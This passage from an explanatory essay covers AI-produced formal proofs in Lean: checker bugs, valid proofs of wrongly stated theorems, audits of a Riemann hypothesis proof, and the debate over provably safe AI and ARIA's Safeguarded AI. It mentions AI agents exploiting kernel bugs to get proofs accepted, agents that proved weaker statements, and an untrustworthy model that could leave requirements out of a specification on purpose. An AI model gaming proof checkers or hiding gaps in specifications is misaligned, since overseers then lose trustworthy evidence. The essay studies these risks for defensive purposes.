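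A larger worry is the compiler and runtime that con-leche needs, since the bug that an AI agent found while attacking lean-zip was in Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. The public Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. By December it included 36 checkers.

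Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Companies that reward agents for accepted proofs still have reason to use several checkers, because an agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to prove the theorem.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A more common problem is that the kernel is right and the theorem does not say what people think it says. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, constructed an example on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two primes. In essence, the misleading version replaces "p + q equals n" with this definition:

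```
def SumsTo (p q n : Nat) : Prop := p + q - n = 0
```

This would be correct for integers, but `Nat`, Lean's type of natural numbers, has no negative numbers, so Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger number from a smaller one as 0. Hence 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as summing to 20. They also count as summing to every other even number from 6 upwards, which makes the theorem trivial. Karazoupis tried this pair on 999,998 even numbers, and only 6 was its actual sum. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

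Such mistakes also happen by accident. Lean gives many operations a default value where mathematics leaves them undefined, so x/0 is 0 and the square root of a negative number is 0. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote 12^(1/7) for the seventh root of 12, which is about 1.43. Lean treated 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, rounded it down to 0 and calculated 12⁰ = 1.

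The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that people can also redefine numbers or basic operations, so that a line looks exactly like a famous theorem but means something else. Reading only the last line of a project is therefore not enough to tell what was proved.

Even when the statement is right, a Lean proof does not confirm the written proof that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) examined OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system producing a Lean proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. This is harmless for somebody who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but the Lean proof is then no evidence for the steps in the written one.

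### What to ask of an AI-written proof

On the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result. In short, they are:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar-looking one?
4. Do the kernel and independent checkers accept the proof?

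In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume so because the code was published with the papers.

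Large proofs make the second question harder than it sounds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

Mickus and Petkevičius turn similar questions into two scores from 0 to 4. The technical score measures how complete the proof is. A written claim without Lean code gets 0, a Lean statement without a proof gets 1, and a proof that depends on unfinished parts gets 2. A complete proof that uses only Lean's standard axioms gets 3. A score of 4 also requires that the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, have reviewed the proof for inclusion. The credited score is lower than the technical score if the Lean statement differs from the original claim.

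Their worked example is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds whenever a and b are at least 0. Suppose an AI system proves it only when both are at least 1. The proof may be complete and earn a technical score of 3, but its credited score is 0 because it does not establish the original claim.

They applied the scores to an online project that searches for faster ways to multiply large integers. The project's website marked 254 of 289 entries (88%) and five of its ten main goals as "Proved". Three of those five proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered only special cases. In a separate session, an AI agent proved 21 theorems towards one of the open goals. The kernel accepted all of them, but the goal depended on none of them. One person audited a single project, so the proportions may not be typical, but the audit shows that a count of accepted theorems can be a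 poor measure of progress.

AI systems are not yet reliable enough to do this audit alone. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be fully formalised were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognised only 52.4% of the statements that matched the originals.

If the kernel has accepted the complete proof, auditors need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. An odd intermediate theorem cannot make the final one false.

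### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 175,187 files, and nobody could have read them in a day. The statement is a single short definition that Mathlib already contained. In ordinary notation, it reads:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The definition leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on because the zeta function is known to be 0 there. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean's version must still have a value.

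Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, to rule out a disguised statement. The two tools mentioned in the first section compared Alpöge's theorem with this file. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the project's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had redefined the zeta function.

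Sutherland completed these checks on the day of the release:

| Check of the 17-million-line proof | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | 16:43 | No errors |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | about 18:17 | Accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
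| lean4lean on every file | about 21:55 | Accepted |

The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof. That is the right behaviour for a checker, but it means users need current versions.

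The next day, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported the same results from computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein had started from Alpöge's published files, scanned them for hidden assumptions, and explained why the Lean statements mean what they should. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the result that day, said that dozens of people had by then compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file. The checkers worked on this exported file, so a malicious program in the original code could not interfere with them.

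Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the company whose AI had helped find the proof also supplied the agent that ran the tests. This is less of a concern because the verdicts came from the proof checkers, both mathematicians published their logs, and many other people repeated the work.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

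The checks established that the theorem is true, but they did not make the proof understandable. Even Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduced the central inequality to thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### Why an AI specification is harder to audit

The Riemann hypothesis suits this kind of audit because its statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for over 150 years, which gave the auditors a standard to compare the Lean definition with. The definition also refers only to mathematical objects, so nobody has to check whether it accurately describes a chip, a user or a company.

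Other mathematical statements are much harder to audit. The Xena blog reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI system from the company Axiom proved the theorem from them, since an error in the list would probably have made the theorem false. A specification of an AI system may not have this safeguard, because omitting a danger usually makes the specification easier to prove.

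Ordinary software often has no precise definition to audit against. Andrews and Zhang point out that "Python" in practice means whatever the standard interpreter does, so their Lean version copies it. Copying cannot define acceptable behaviour for a chatbot, because every harmful answer would satisfy a specification that described what the chatbot does.

Someone therefore has to write down which answers are harmful, and reasonable people will disagree about many of them. That person would also have to keep the specification up to date. The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, but a rule that only authorised staff may download a model's weights has to be updated whenever one of those staff leaves the company.

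## The proposal to prove AI systems safe, and its critics

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system will not cause harm in the world, which is much more ambitious than proving a property of a network, a program or a log. Such a proof needs a specification of harm and a formal description of the system's surroundings. Supporters believe that very capable AI will be too dangerous without such proofs. Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification and the description accurately enough for the proof to mean much.

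### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware block any program or action that lacks a proof of safety. AI systems would discover useful knowledge and algorithms and turn them into proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. A global standard would require powerful chips and operating systems to run only such code.

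Most of this code would be ordinary programs, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and AI would then rewrite what they had learned as ordinary programs. This step is very difficult, since researchers can so far explain only small networks well enough to prove much about their accuracy.

Physical machines would have similar checks. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and release it from drones. The design software, the graphics processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all four checks.

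The main attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a machine checks it. Humans would remain in charge of the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving AI systems safe is probably the only way to control very powerful AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

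The inference from a missing proof to an unsafe system works for a finite computer whose rules the axioms describe completely, but it fails if the axioms leave something out. If they describe the lock on a laboratory door but not the door itself, no proof can show that the door withstands a kick, because the axioms allow it to be made of cardboard. The real door may still be steel. A proof can therefore be missing only because the description is incomplete. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

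### Three parts and their levels

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a formal description of how the AI affects the world (the paper calls it a "world model"), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The guarantee has roughly this form:

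> If the world behaves as the description states, the probability that the system violates the specification is at most p.

A proof that violations are impossible is the special case in which p is 0.

The paper ranks ways of providing each part by how much safety they would offer if they succeeded. The table paraphrases the three scales, which differ in length and cannot be compared with each other.

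| Level | Description of the world | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal descriptions, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
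| 3 | Causal descriptions that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Descriptions proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that humans audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
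| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

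Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They do not require the top level for every part, and they say one system can combine several levels. For example, an engineer might use a very strict description for a sensor and a weaker one for the people around it.

Some useful theorems need neither a complete simulation of physics nor a specification of everything people value, though critics often argue as if the proposal required both. For example, the refund rule from the section on permission rules holds for every request an agent could make, so it needs no description of the world. Its specification is handwritten and limited, which corresponds to level 3.

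The paper also does not require a prediction of what each person will do. A description can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of them. This makes the description more likely to be true but the theorem harder to prove, because the system has to be safe under even the worst behaviour in the set.

### A car in a crosswind

A recent example shows how such a proof works when the physics is simple. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, proved that a car steered by a neural network never leaves a straight road, however long it drives. The formal description has four lines, where a dash marks the new value after one step:

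```
wind'     = wind + shift
position' = position + velocity + wind'
sensor'   = position' + error
velocity' = velocity + network(sensor', sensor)
```

Position and velocity are measured sideways from the middle of the road. The wind may shift by at most 1 at each step, and the sensor may be wrong by at most 0.25. The description allows every wind shift within the limit, without predicting which will occur.

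The network receives the latest sensor reading, a, and the one before it, b. It has to satisfy this property:

> If a and b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then network(a, b) differs from b − 2·a by less than 1.25.

To see where b − 2·a comes from, suppose the car was at position 1 and is now at 2. It is drifting by 1 per step, so without a correction it would next be at 3. A change in velocity of 1 − 2·2 = −3 would bring it back to the middle.

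The car would return exactly to the middle if the network always output b − 2·a, the sensor were perfect and the wind stayed the same. Its actual distance from the middle is therefore at most the sum of four errors. The latest sensor error counts twice because a is doubled:

> distance < 2·0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3

When the car is less than 3 units from the middle, the sensor reading is between −3.25 and 3.25, so the network's property applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no wind, the same argument applies at every step, so the car never leaves a road that extends 3 units to each side.

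The proof has two parts:

> The network has property ψ.
>
> For every function f, if f has property ψ, then a car steered by f never leaves the road.

Marabou, the network verifier described earlier, establishes the first part. The researchers proved the second in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Their tool, Vehicle, translates a single specification of ψ for both Marabou and the proof assistants, which avoids mismatches between two handwritten versions.

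Much of the physics is in the assumptions:

| What the theorem assumes | What could differ on a real road |
|---|---|
| The wind shifts by at most 1 per step | A gust may be stronger |
| The sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 | Dirt or a fault may cause a larger error |
| Position changes by exactly velocity plus wind | Tyres, friction and the car's weight also matter |
| Velocity changes exactly as the network commands | Steering responds late and has limits |
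| Time advances in equal steps | The car keeps moving between steps |
| The road is straight | Roads bend |

The description doesn't limit the total strength of the wind, so it allows a physically absurd case in which the wind increases by 1 at each of 100 steps and reaches 100. The theorem still holds in this case because the description also lets the car move sideways at about 100 in the opposite direction.

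The proof assistants also do not check the network. They take ψ as an assumption, so a reader has to trust Marabou and Vehicle. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can check that the network file's hash has not changed since Marabou verified the network. Daggitt and colleagues suggest importing certificates from the network verifier in future, which would remove the need to trust its search.

### An antibiotic and a patient

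The same researchers verified a neural network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

The formal description treats the body as a single container of blood with volume V. The drug enters it at a rate kₐ and leaves it at a rate kₑ. At time t after a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

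> C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t)).

After each dose, the drug's concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Marabou proved that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds the limit. The device may give a new dose only after the previous one has peaked, so the drug from earlier doses can only decline, and the total stays below the sum that Marabou bounded. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines completes the argument.

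This theorem avoids simulating every cell, but it depends on the rates being right. One example command sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5. If a patient's kidneys removed the drug at half the assumed rate, the peak from a single dose would be about 40% higher. The theorem also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration and that the other four measurements stay the same. Its formula adds up only the doses the device has given, so it appears to leave out any drug already in the blood.

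The specification is also one-sided. A network that always chose a dose of 0 would satisfy it, but the patient's infection would go untreated.

### Does the description match the world?

The best-known objection is that a theorem applies to symbols, and no set of symbols exactly describes the physical world, where harm happens. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part scheme has only moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the description matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to work directly on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

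Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for errors in the description. If the description is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is correct, but somebody has to estimate ε from evidence, and an opponent may look for situations in which the description is wrong.

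They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so accurate enough descriptions must be possible. This does not quite follow, because the AI's predictions may be in a form that nobody can audit, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy and interpretability can conflict. The guarantee also has to cover every possible plan, which is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs.

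A more convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal description at least makes them explicit. The car theorem, for example, includes the assumption that wind shifts are at most 1. A monitor could detect larger shifts and hand control to a backup system, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. This also answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because writing the description and the monitor requires much the same work as threat modelling.

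Defenders often point out that engineers have never had an exact description of a bridge, but their rules and calculations produce millions of bridges that stand for decades. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. One could write the engineers' rules in Lean and require an AI to prove that its design follows them. Buyers could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

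Critics answer that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still has a fatal flaw. Even honest designers have found such gaps by accident. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for the twisting it set off.

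Defenders of the proposal accept that today's rules would not withstand such an opponent, and see this as a reason to develop stricter ones. Stricter rules would help only if they covered the flaws an opponent could find. A proof that a design follows the rules is useful against careless or dishonest builders, but it does not protect against flaws the rules don't cover.

Choosing how much detail to model is difficult too. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. In a simple circuit diagram, generators never fail, so a proof that the ship keeps its power would be easy but worthless. A description of every atom in the generator would be far too large to use. Defenders respond that engineers can set limits on the probability of failure and design ships and ports so that one failure does less damage. This is sensible, but those limits have to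 come from measurements, which a proof cannot replace.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research topic. It notes that sound simplifications of physical laws, level 4 on the scale for descriptions, "remain challenging to construct".

### Missing data

Even perfect laws of physics would not be enough to predict what happens in a particular case without data about its starting conditions. Critics give the example of a new virus. Predicting its effects precisely would require detailed data about the human body and a simulation lasting years. In 2022 researchers simulated just 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

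Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, with the example of whether a molecule is toxic. They propose to infer the missing facts from data and make cautious allowances for uncertainty. This is reasonable as a general policy, but it does not provide a way to obtain a useful upper limit on the danger of an unfamiliar virus. If the allowances are large enough to be safe, the verifier may have to reject almost every sequence.

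Defenders also say that critics have chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the task. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be:

> For every order, if the sequence contains an entry from list L, the machine does not make it.

This theorem is about a program that compares strings of letters, so proving it does not require simulating the body. Biologists would still have to write the list, and a dangerous sequence missing from it would pass.

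However, some proponents do hold the position the critics attack. Tegmark and Omohundro want any biochemical designs that AI produces to be "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which an AI uses a description of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk from any given sequence stays below a conservative limit. The objection about missing data is strong against these goals but weak against the list.

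### The labour of writing proofs

Critics also used to point out that formal proofs took experts years to write. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro themselves named writing verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps, but they expected AI to take over both. Some critics replied that AI would not help much until it was superintelligent, and that this would be too late.

The defenders were right about proofs. AI systems now write proofs of many millions of lines, as earlier sections described. When the language models R1 and o3 were new, Omohundro wrote that AI theorem proving and verified software and hardware would soon be "powerful and widely available", which was a good forecast for software.

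Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialised system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know too little about the outside world to be dangerous. General-purpose models have turned out to write proofs well without this restriction. But if an untrustworthy model also helps to write the specification, no proof-checking kernel can detect requirements that the model deliberately omits.

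AI has made less difference to specifications and descriptions of the world. Leaving something out usually makes a proof easier, so attempting a proof would not reveal that the description of the car omits strong gusts, and someone has to measure the wind to find that out.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even if a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof of safety, the buyer still has to know that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Checking this is even harder for a chatbot's users, who see only text arriving over the internet. Critics conclude that proofs about deployed systems would require intensive and continuous inspection, which AI companies might refuse.

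Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when they do. Without the keys, the machine could no longer prove to others that it was genuine. They acknowledge that these devices need formal descriptions of every physically possible attack, so the first objection also applies to the hardware.

For software, the objection has weakened since 2024. The cryptographic proofs and attestations described earlier can link a reply to a particular model without revealing its weights. They cannot show that a synthesiser contains the right chemicals or that a car's sensor is clean. People will still have to inspect physical machines, although with a precise specification they would at least know what to look for.

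### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the proposal into practice since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led until Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, took over. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an output through only after verifying it.

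ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported the first major change. The programme had planned to fund a team to train AI for this kind of work, but Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to learn most of the necessary skills. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the programme's tools.

The Safeguarded AI programme later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

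The main planned product is an open-source toolkit in which many AI agents can work at once, writing formal descriptions, specifications and proofs. Its database would store a theorem only after checking the proof. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for the toolkit, but much of the design was still a list of goals. For one application, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of formal descriptions of how those chains operate.

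In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. A firewall's specification is also relatively manageable, because it concerns which messages may pass. However, the firewall would not guarantee that the power grid stays stable.

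ARIA attributes the programme's changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of describing the physical world. Even so, the programme has moved to an area where the critics' objections are weakest. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA also sought teams to attack the verified systems, which is a sensible way to look for threats that the specifications leave out.

Ammann now agrees with the critics that the remaining difficulty lies in specifications and assumptions. As proofs become longer and easier to produce, she expects trust to depend increasingly on these, and people will have to audit them. The programme is therefore funding tools that show auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as well as research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. The disagreement is now mainly about how far such tools can help outside software.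 Energy grids, transport and medical devices remain on the programme's list of later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another round of funding for applications.
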